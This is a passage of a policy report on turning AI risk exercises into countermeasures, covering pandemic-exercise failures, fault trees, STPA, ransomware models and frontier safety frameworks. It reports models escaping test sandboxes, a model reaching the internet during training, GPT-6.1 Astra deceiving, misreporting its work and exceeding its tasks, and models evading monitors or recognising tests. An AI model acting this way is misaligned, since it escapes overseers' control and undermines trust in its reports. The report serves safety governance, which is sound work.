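In other cases people have the idea but nobody decides whether to use it. At their February 2017 meeting, ministers agreed that the government should consider encouraging non-essential workers to stay at home, plan for pandemics with different characteristics, and look at more radical ways to control transmission. None of these appeared in the board's work plan two months later. The Department of Health had also begun to study how East Asian countries quarantined people, then put the work on hold when it reviewed its priorities. Another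 meeting of experts would have helped little, because a minister needed to choose a policy and pay for it, or reject it and give a reason.

The easiest of these problems to notice is a recommendation without an owner. In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, health officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS. It produced 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a paper on South Korea's experience and a plan comparing quarantine with voluntary isolation. The Department of Health was supposed to allocate the actions but never did. It partly completed some of them, but not the paper on South Korea or the quarantine plan. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, did not learn that Alice had taken place until 2022.

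NHS England led the surge plan, but naming it as the owner was not enough to get a decision, because it could not decide alone how much the country should spend on beds that would normally stay empty. Having ministers chair Cygnus did not solve this either, although earlier cases suggested that workshops need people with authority and money. The ministers attended for a few hours, then returned to departments with more urgent work.

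The comparison with AI has limits. Influenza had been at the top of the government's list of risks for years, and most of the countermeasures were old. A 2005 report on the SARS epidemic had found that contact tracing, quarantine and isolation at home could control such an outbreak without a vaccine or a rapid test. British exercises had identified the need for contact tracing, protective equipment and extra hospital capacity as early as 2003. The main failure was in carrying out countermeasures rather than devising them. Nobody has a comparable set of measures that have worked before against an AI system that evades human control, and the players in RAND's exercises lacked both ideas for countermeasures and people responsible for carrying them out.

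British planners concentrated on influenza and assumed that they could not stop a pandemic virus from spreading, so no exercise covered mass testing or a lockdown. The idea of stopping the spread was available in South Korea and Taiwan but had not entered British plans. Finishing all 22 Cygnus lessons would have helped hospitals and care homes, but would not have produced a national system for testing and tracing. A later inquiry report, of 19 November 2026, found that Britain had no such mass system for several months, although scientists had developed an effective test by mid-January 2020, according to Vesti.bg's *Нов доклад разкрива провал в началото на COVID-19 пандемията*, which cites The Independent.

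Cygnus may also be an unusually bad case. It became famous because a pandemic followed, whereas an exercise whose lessons prevented a disaster would not lead to a public inquiry. AI safeguards could be easier to carry out, since a few companies control the most advanced models while thousands run care homes. But the government finished only eight lessons about its best-known risk, so there is little reason to expect it to act on a list of AI measures unless somebody keeps checking.

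### What the inquiry asked for and what the government did

Hallett recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, covering the first outbreak through to repeated waves. She also recommended that governments publish a report within three months of any emergency exercise, publish an action plan within six months stating who will do what, and keep these reports and plans in one online archive. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* also call for red teams from outside government to challenge official plans, and for an independent body, set up by law, to assess how prepared the country is.

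The UK Government accepted part of this in January 2025, and the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) described its progress that July.

| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| Pandemic exercise every three years | Regular exercises, but no promise of a three-year interval |
| Exercise report within three months | Up to 12 months for the largest exercises |
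| One online archive | Still testing options in July 2025 |
| Red teams from outside government | A pilot in autumn 2025, with a wider service due in autumn 2026 under the Government Office for Science |
| Independent body set up by law | Declined; expert panels with outside chairs to start work in April 2026 |

The government did hold a large exercise, Pegasus, on three days in September and October 2025. It dealt with a new enterovirus from a fictional island (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Each phase involved 6,000 professionals, according to Parallel Parliament's *Exercise Pegasus 2025 Debate* (2026). The phases covered the virus's emergence, containment and later effects, so Pegasus tested what Cygnus had left out. It was the first exercise of its kind in almost a decade (Scottish Government, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026).

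Some of its early findings went into a new pandemic strategy in March 2026, which replaced the outdated one from 2011. In the strategy, the government promises another draft bill, covering all kinds of pandemic, and better services for mass testing and contact tracing, National Health Executive reported. Judging by Cygnus, the bill is more likely than the testing and tracing services to be ready on time. The testing services have a better chance than the old surge plan did, because the UK Health Security Agency already exists to run them and the government announced £1 billion for health protection alongside the strategy.

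Official progress reports still need careful reading. By July 2026 the Scottish Government counted six of the nine recommendations that applied to it as "delivered and closed". It had sent closing reports to the inquiry on five recommendations that year. One of the five was for regular exercises, which are an ongoing duty, and another was for the independent body, which the UK government had declined to create.

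The inquiry's timetable, counted from the last day of Pegasus in October 2025, would have required a report by the end of January 2026 and an action plan by the end of April. The UK government planned a further phase, on recovery, for summer 2026, and its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* promises the full report for winter 2026. That report does not seem to have appeared by early December, so outsiders cannot yet check whether each lesson has an owner and a deadline.

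## Using fault trees and risk models to place countermeasures

An official with 22 lessons from an exercise and money to act on eight has to choose among them, and the exercise is little help because it follows only one course of events. Engineers in other dangerous industries have long faced the same choice. They diagram the causes of an accident and look for the places where a countermeasure would block the most paths to the harm. Jackson and colleagues trace this approach to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by breaking it into smaller events and giving each a probability. Several groups now want to do the same for AI.

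### From a story to a fault tree

A fault tree begins with the harm, which engineers call the top event, and works backwards. Analysts ask what could directly cause the harm, then what could cause each of those causes, until they reach failures too simple to need breaking down, called basic events. Gates connect the levels. Failure passes through an OR gate if any input occurs, and through an AND gate only if all of them do.

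Formally, each basic event has the value 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not, and any combination of values that causes the top event is a cut set (*Fuzzy Fault Trees*, 2025). *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines a minimal cut set as the smallest combination of failures that together cause the top event. Preventing any one event in a minimal cut set disables the whole set, so preventing an event that appears in many of them is probably a good use of money. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) shows how investigators can also use minimal cut sets after an accident to work out why it happened.

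This example and its numbers are invented. Criminals who plan their attacks with AI want to black out a city for more than a day. They can get into the power company's control system by three independent routes. In a given year, the probability is 0.04 that they trick an employee into revealing a password, 0.02 that they hide malware in a supplier's software update, and 0.01 that they bribe an insider. The blackout lasts more than a day only if the engineers also fail to restore power by hand, which has a probability of 0.5.

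The three routes feed an OR gate. Its output and the failed recovery feed an AND gate. The chance that at least one route succeeds is 1 − (0.96 × 0.98 × 0.99), or about 0.069. Multiplying this by the 0.5 chance that recovery fails gives about 0.034. Each of the three minimal cut sets combines one route with the failed recovery, so workshop participants who drew this tree would see that recovery matters in every case before estimating any probabilities.

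| Countermeasure | Yearly chance of a long blackout | The same, with an unlisted fourth route of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Close the password route | 0.015 | 0.029 |
| Close the supplier route | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| Close the insider route | 0.030 | 0.044 |
| Halve the chance that recovery fails | 0.017 | 0.024 |
| Close the password route and halve the chance that recovery fails | 0.007 | 0.015 |

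If the list of routes is complete, closing the password route is slightly better than improving recovery. But improving recovery is better if there is a fourth, unlisted route with a probability above about 0.009, which is lower than the probability of any listed route. If a red team keeps finding new routes, the company therefore has a reason to spend more on recovery.

To build such a tree, experts have to list the routes, judge whether they are independent and estimate a probability for each. The finished tree shows the company which step each countermeasure blocks. The company can also test one of the estimates by running restoration drills and counting how many fail. It has to add the cost of each countermeasure and the person responsible for it, because the tree includes neither.

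### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forwards from a single event. Starting with the intrusion, analysts ask at each branch whether the next line of defence works. Suppose an alarm has a 0.6 probability of warning the power company's engineers in time. The engineers restore power within a day with a probability of 0.7 if warned and 0.2 if not. Their overall chance of success is (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.4 × 0.2), which gives the 0.5 in the fault tree.

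The company now has a better idea of what halving the chance of failure would involve. It could raise the alarm's reliability to 0.9 and train the engineers until they succeed with a probability of 0.8 after a warning and 0.3 without one. The chance of success would then be (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.3), or 0.75. The countermeasure therefore requires both a monitoring system and a training programme, which may well belong to different departments.

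A bow-tie diagram combines both directions, with the intrusion in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Analysts mark preventive countermeasures on the left and reactive ones on the right. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend bow-ties to AI developers because they are simple and focus on controls. They suspect that fault and event trees on their own may be too simplistic for catastrophic AI risks, which involve political and economic forces as well as technical failures.

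Experts can draw a bow-tie without estimating anything, so it suits a short workshop. It is especially good at exposing missing countermeasures. In Bloomberg's account of the Arizona session on cyberattacks, for example, the defence consisted of noticing the attack. On a bow-tie, everyone could have seen that the defenders had offered nothing for an attack that went unnoticed.

### Shared causes

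The calculation for the power company assumed that the routes were independent. That assumption is often wrong for AI, because a model that writes more convincing emails to employees will probably also be better at finding and destroying backups. Jackson and colleagues write that AI capabilities tend to rise together, but that most current risk models treat them as independent.

A Bayesian network can represent such connections. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its direct causes. In the invented example, suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the criminals have a much more capable AI model, which makes each route three times as likely to succeed and raises the chance that recovery fails from 0.5 to 0.8. The yearly chance of a long blackout is then about 0.158 if they have the model and 0.034 if they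 don't, for a weighted average of about 0.059.

Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards. An intrusion is almost three times as likely if the criminals have the better model. If one occurs, the chance that they have it rises from 0.2 to about 0.42, and the chance that recovery will fail rises from 0.56 to about 0.63. This gives the company a reason to disconnect its backups as soon as it detects any intrusion, before it knows who is responsible. Analysts can also use the network to find countermeasures outside the company. If the AI's developer could keep the model away from criminals, the risk would fall back to 0.034, because intrusion by all three routes would become less likely and recovery would become more likely.

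This flexibility requires experts to make many more estimates. An event with ten causes, each of which either happens or does not, needs a probability for each of 2^10, or 1,024, combinations. The arrows also cannot form a loop, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so a standard network cannot directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly reacting to one another.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

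In the Arizona story about the scheduler that took over the data centres, every part did its job. The scheduler improved its score, and the queue accepted the shutdown command as it would any other task. The engineer Nancy Leveson's work on such accidents led to System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that fault trees deal with broken components, but most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions between components that each work as designed.

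Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, divide STPA into four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses that the organisation cannot accept, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what, including the commands that go down and the information that comes back up.
3. They ask of each command whether it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
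4. They work out how this could happen, and also how a correct command might fail to take effect.

The last step almost exactly matches what happened to the scheduler's engineers, whose correct command never took effect. Analysts following the checklist would have had to consider that possibility even if nobody had thought of the story.

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA to an invented but typical AI company that lets an AI agent write code for the company's systems. They listed six losses, including the loss of human control over the company's code or infrastructure, and eight hazards. They turned each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. For example, the hazard that safeguards do not match what the model can do became the constraint that they must match it at all times. If they don't, a second constraint requires the company to detect the mismatch, then strengthen the safeguards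 or restrict the model. A third sets out how to repair the damage.

One of the dangerous commands they found is an order to stop the agent that comes too late. This can happen without any broken part, because the overseers may have to follow a slow decision procedure after seeing the problem, or the warning may reach them late. For an agent that works faster than its overseers can intervene, the analysis leads to a more specific countermeasure, which is to slow the agent down or hold back its output until the overseers have caught up. Doing so gives up some of the agent's speed, which is one reason companies use such agents. A company could test the countermeasure by planting a harmless violation and timing how long the agent takes to stop.

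*Beyond the ML Model* (2023), an earlier analysis of image generators, also describes a case of delay in which a safety team supplies new output filters too late for the product team. Workshop participants might easily record "filter the outputs" as a finished countermeasure without asking when the filter has to be ready.

Carlucci and colleagues used a related method to examine the rules that AI companies publish. They found four tasks without a named owner, including pausing or restricting a model. In the published rules, the companies named someone who could expand a model's use inside the company, but nobody who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these tasks privately, but outsiders cannot tell who must act in an emergency.

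STPA requires experts to know how an organisation works, but Carlucci and colleagues had only public documents. They acknowledge that other analysts could have drawn a different diagram and found different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest how the dangerous commands might come about. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) found such models effective at working through the checklist, but software that relies on them can introduce new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to one such tool and found, among other hazards, that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its validation errors.

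Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank their hazards because they had no data on how often each occurs and thought numbers would look more reliable than they were. An official with limited money therefore gets a better list than most workshops produce, but still has to decide which hazards to address first.

### A ransomware model in dollars

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine quantitative models of cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm it does. They represented the models as Bayesian networks and used simulation to combine the uncertainties.

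Their most fully documented model concerns criminal gangs of about ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gangs steal a company's files, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without help from AI, Murray and colleagues estimated the yearly harm as follows:

10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 chance of success × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The figure of ten gangs rests on rough assumptions. Murray and colleagues started with about 700 groups that use other criminals' ransomware and assumed that about 200 of them were gangs of the right size. They assumed that 40 per cent of the 200 attacked companies of this size, that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted files, and that 29 per cent of these broke in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine gangs, which they rounded to ten, with a plausible range of one to 40.

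Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part in a two-round Delphi study to estimate how AI would change the model's numbers. Each expert made 50 estimates, covering ten factors in the model at five levels of AI ability. An AI's level depended on the hardest task it could solve in a standard hacking test. For each estimate, experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. These questions are meant to reduce overconfidence, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Professional forecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts revised their answers individually.

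The process was too slow and expensive to repeat eight times, so for the other models Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts. They compared the two methods on the ransomware case. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts expected AI to increase total harm much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

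Even the simulated experts, who disagreed less, produced a very wide range. They estimated that with the best AI of October 2025, these gangs would cause between about $9 million and $1.7 billion in harm a year, most likely near $100 million. For an AI that could solve every task in the tests, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. Much more capable models have come out since then, so the higher range is probably more relevant now.

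The model is more useful for comparing countermeasures than for setting a regulatory limit on harm, because its range spans a factor of 200. In the version without AI, a successful attack costs roughly $815,000, of which about $650,000 is for recovery and $165,000 is the average ransom across all victims, most of whom do not pay. Halving recovery costs through better backups would therefore cut the total harm by about 40 per cent, while ending all ransom payments would directly cut it by only about 20 per cent. A ban on paying might also persuade some gangs to give up, but the model does not include this effect, so someone would have to estimate it separately. Murray and colleagues also left out how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, partly because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster.

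Across the nine models, AI seemed to help attackers most with breaking in, running malicious code and doing the final damage, so defenders could look at those steps first. But in two of the models, attacks appeared less harmful with current AI than without AI. Murray and colleagues think this was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder attackers, and partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages. They advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

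### What 22 experts thought was missing

In 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the results of their workshop on AI risk modelling, comparing two proposals. The scenario-based method, which Murray and colleagues used, follows particular attacks step by step and estimates the yearly damage. The other method starts from a decision a government or company must make, such as whether to pause the release of a model. It uses a Bayesian network that includes both defences and attackers' abilities to estimate the probability that a threat has crossed an agreed limit.

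| | Scenario-based estimation | Network for setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A type of attacker, target and method | A level of risk that should trigger a response |
| Main result | Expected harm per year, with a range | Probability that the risk is above the limit |
| Best suited to | Finding the steps where a defence would help most | Deciding when a pause or an audit is necessary |
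| Main difficulty | Covers only the scenarios that somebody selected | Needs many probabilities that few experts can estimate |

The proposals overlap more than the table suggests, since Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks. The comparison isn't independent, because people who developed both proposals helped write the workshop paper. Their stake in the proposals may have influenced one of the paper's main conclusions, that quantitative models are necessary.

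Jackson and colleagues argue that most work on catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. Scenarios have become more sophisticated, but without probabilities they are hard to use for choosing between countermeasures, setting limits or comparing policies. The threatcasting groups of 2017 had this problem and could not tell which of their proposed actions would reduce the danger most. Jackson and colleagues add that building a model helps even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it exposes assumptions and bottlenecks, as the fault tree did for the power company.

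One method they describe, by Wisakanto and colleagues, falls between a story and a precise probability. It adapts the nuclear industry's probabilistic risk assessment to AI. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect, instead of starting with well-known scenarios. They trace paths to harm forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, then place each risk in a band and record their assumptions. Choosing a band is easier for experts than giving a point estimate, and the method might also reveal dangers that nobody has made into a story.

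The workshop participants broadly agreed that the field needs several models rather than one. If models with different assumptions all rank countermeasures in the same order, a government can act on that ranking even if the models' estimates of the damage differ widely.

Their research priorities include:

- tests of AI systems designed for particular threat scenarios, with common standards for reporting the results
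- ways to judge how much of the total risk a set of scenarios covers, and how much detail the data can support
- ways to combine models that disagree
- studies of whether professional forecasters or language models can replace scarce experts
- experiments that check single parts of a model, for example by measuring how much an AI helps novice hackers
- independent evaluators, legal protection for people who report a risk in good faith, and rules on who may see sensitive details

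Most urgently, Jackson and colleagues want institutions to keep the models up to date. They want revisions to be triggered by new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable AI, rather than to wait for a fixed date. Several governments already expect developers to assess catastrophic risks, but the workshop found no agreement on what a good assessment involves.

### Missing routes, poor estimates and false precision

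**Critics can object that the worst dangers will be ones nobody put in the model.** Murray and colleagues accept this for entirely new kinds of attack, which they say need a different approach. Workshop participants suggested that many current methods produce a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can be good enough for choosing between countermeasures, but it cannot show that a system is safe. The invented example supports the first point, since better recovery also helped against the unlisted route. But the ranking of countermeasures can still be wrong if the model leaves out the routes that one of them would have worked best against.

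A capable AI that deliberately evades its overseers is even harder to model. Carlucci and colleagues concluded that step-by-step probability estimates do not yet work for loss of control, because there is no agreed list of steps and no such catastrophe has happened. They also tried a method that looks at how ordinary working practices drift, but it assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls.

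**The experts' estimates may also be poor.** In the ransomware study, one expert's estimate was a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, which suggests that the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Experts whose estimates were far from the group's average should have been less certain, but some were not. Murray and colleagues reply that the nuclear industry also relies on expert judgment, and that discussion and averaging reduce individual errors. This is reasonable, but nobody can yet check whether the group's average was right. Using language models instead of experts is cheaper, but Jackson and colleagues warn that it is circular for AI systems to estimate the dangers of AI, particularly once they can recognise that they are taking part in an assessment.

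Some workshop participants doubted that the available data justified building complicated models, because more detail can create a false sense of accuracy. The modellers' best answer is to publish their figures with ranges and vary them to see how the results change. Experts who disagree can then point to the number they think is wrong, which they can't do when a risk is only rated "high".

In the invented example, if the chance of losing a password is 0.03 instead of 0.04, improving recovery becomes slightly better than closing the lost-password route. An error of one percentage point is enough to change which countermeasure ranks first, so the company should treat the two as equal and choose by cost. Closing the insider route is clearly the weakest option with either figure, so the company can reject it even though the estimates are too rough to identify the best one.

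The Reactor Safety Study had a similar history. In 1978 a review group concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The criticism of the study's overall probabilities was justified, but the study had correctly identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk, while regulators had concentrated on large broken pipes.

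## Company safety frameworks that tie threats to safeguards

A risk model can show which countermeasure would help most, but someone still has to decide when to require it. Leading AI developers try to decide this in advance in frontier safety frameworks, public documents about how they will handle their most advanced models. OpenAI published its first one in December 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to write frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published theirs.

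Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer has said specified safeguards must be in place. A threshold resembles a flag in threatcasting, except that the company watching for it also has to act on it.

### From a workshop to a rule

The process usually begins with threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the developers' industry body, describes how companies do this for cyberattacks. They list the tools, skills and money an attack requires, and the attackers they have in mind, from novices to well-resourced professional groups. They then look for the worst outcomes, partly by studying past disasters such as the NotPetya malware. Next they trace how an AI model could contribute to such an outcome, and set a threshold where its help would make a serious difference.

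Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* committed the company to periodic exercises that start with an expert workshop to find new catastrophic outcomes. Meta also promised to hold an exercise in advance whenever it expects a model to go well beyond the state of the art. A company that hosts such a workshop can turn a new scenario into a test and delay a release if the model fails, which nobody at the Arizona workshop could do.

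The company running an exercise also chooses who takes part. Meta's earlier framework promised to include outside experts only "where relevant". In April 2026 Meta replaced it with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The new framework includes outside experts "where appropriate", so Meta could still hold every exercise without them.

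### Cyberattacks in OpenAI's framework

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria. The AI must have a plausible path to causing the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in that way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

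OpenAI considers both the risk that a malicious user could get a model to help with a cyberattack and the risk that the model could attack someone without being asked. A model that attacks without being asked might also break into the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it, which would weaken the safeguards against every other danger.

The framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes a bottleneck that limits the scale of attacks, for example by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

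To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, since a determined attacker might get around the refusals. It runs automated tests first, and experts can investigate further if the results leave doubts. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on what the model can do, because better tools may later let it do more.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff list the ways the harm could happen after release and choose a safeguard for each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and how well it has to perform. For instance, they could test account checks by having a red team try to open many accounts under false identities.

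The group then recommends whether to release the model. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

| | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Step it breaks | A user gets help with an attack, or the model attacks by itself | The same, including during development |
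| Who must act | OpenAI's staff, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The same |
| Cost | Not stated | Not stated |
| How one could tell that it works | Each safeguard needs a measure and a pass mark, but OpenAI gives no pass marks | No standard yet |
| Who answers for it | The chief executive or a designated person | The same |

At the High threshold, this comes closer to meeting the yardstick than almost anything the workshops produced. OpenAI had not worked out safeguards for the Critical threshold, and promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. Halting is a countermeasure with a clear owner, but the framework doesn't define what counts as further development or how good the new safeguards must be.

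OpenAI also made the task easier by choosing which threats to track. A workshop red team can raise any danger, but OpenAI's tracked list excludes dangers that nobody can measure. The gap between threats and countermeasures is smaller partly because the hardest threats are not on the list.

### How twelve frameworks scored

In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI compared the twelve published frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

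| Area | Median score | Score for combining the companies' best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The companies therefore scored slightly worse on identifying threats than on dealing with them, the reverse of the usual complaint about workshops. The five-point difference means little, since the criteria for one area may be stricter than those for the other. The score for identifying threats was low because most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks, as they concentrate on categories they have already chosen. Open-ended workshops are good at finding unknown risks, so regular workshops like Meta's could fill this gap.

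Safeguards also differ much more than their scores show. Companies can describe access controls and filters in some detail, but for loss of control they mostly describe research they hope to do. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero.

SaferAI's researchers assessed whether a document contained a commitment, not whether the commitment was good or whether the company kept it. They took their criteria from a framework that some of them had designed. A low score could mean that a company does careful work in private, does little, or disagrees with SaferAI about what to write down. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more useful result is that a company could score 54 per cent by copying what its competitors already promise, so the low median can't be explained only by better commitments being impossible.

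### What Europe and California require

Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but two jurisdictions now attach legal duties to them. The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. These companies can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk. The Code also requires "state of the art" risk modelling but, as Jackson and colleagues point out, does not define the term.

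California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which must also cover models they use only inside the company. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines could encourage companies to make vague commitments, because a promise to respond "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to answer every alarm within 30 minutes.

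In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to both sets of rules with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In it, the company notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law. An attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's threshold for a catastrophe but not severe enough for the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many smaller harms, but these do not have the same thresholds and decision procedure.

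### The first model rated Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A few weeks later, OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for the first time, to a different model called Astra. On 7 August the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and by 1 September it was sure. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

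OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Some of the new safeguards date from the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI tightened them and added others because of the rating.

| Safeguard | Step it should block | Known cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers and restricted networks | The model reaches outside systems during training or tests | Delays to research |
| Encryption and tighter access for saved copies of the model | Someone steals the model | Does not prevent misuse by permitted users |
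| Monitoring whenever the model uses tools | The model continues an unauthorised action | Computing costs, and the model can sometimes evade it |
| An alignment test before employees may use the model | A badly behaved model gets wider access | The model may recognise the test |
| Stronger training to refuse harmful requests | A user gets help with an attack | Some disguised requests still succeed |
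| Advanced cyber functions for approved users only | An unknown attacker uses them | Legitimate defenders lose access too |

The framework gave no figures for several of these, but OpenAI later published them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company also admitted the restrictions would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding flaws in their own systems.

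In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but refusals cannot be the only safeguard because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker with five tries would have about a 36 per cent chance (1 − 0.915^5) of getting an answer. The true figure could be much lower, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and can close accounts.

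It is hard to judge whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development. It had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. After 7 August it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules and held back its largest training run until 28 August. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls. The company could argue that it had specified the safeguards by then and was free to continue.

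In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead it listed Astra's safeguards in blog posts and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. At the end of September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, according to Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI has not published a standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so outsiders cannot check Astra's safeguards against one.

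Under a rule OpenAI announced in August, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train without internet access found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that the monitor raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. If this was a top-priority alarm, the response was slower than the rule called for. OpenAI then suspended training, tests and tool use for its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions.

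In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI gave safety drills less priority in favour of continuous red teaming. Three months later, RAND researchers recommended that developers practise escalation regularly. Red teaming can show whether a model gets past a monitor, but a drill is better for testing whether the person on call will stop an expensive training run at night.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays on the shelf

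On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It made the decision because of the model's behavior rather than a new level of ability. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always report accurately what it had done, and went beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating with users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

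OpenAI's framework can count a model's good behaviour as a safeguard. If a model is capable of severe harm, OpenAI has to show that it is unlikely to cause that harm on its own, for example by showing that it consistently follows instructions. If the model fails on this point, OpenAI has to add other safeguards or hold it back.

OpenAI's decision to hold a model back close to its planned release, in a competitive market, is some of the best evidence that a company can stop at the last moment. No team in the Intelligence Rising games ever did. The stakes were lower than in the games, though, because OpenAI could expect to release another model soon. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

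OpenAI's published framework does not state how much deception is too much, so nobody outside the company could have used it to predict the decision to scrap the GPT-6.1 Astra launch. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the public does not know which ones. A company that keeps its pass mark private could lower it next time without outsiders noticing.

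OpenAI has since described its process in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these cases, which leaves open who has to approve each stage. The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

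### Outside tests of the rating

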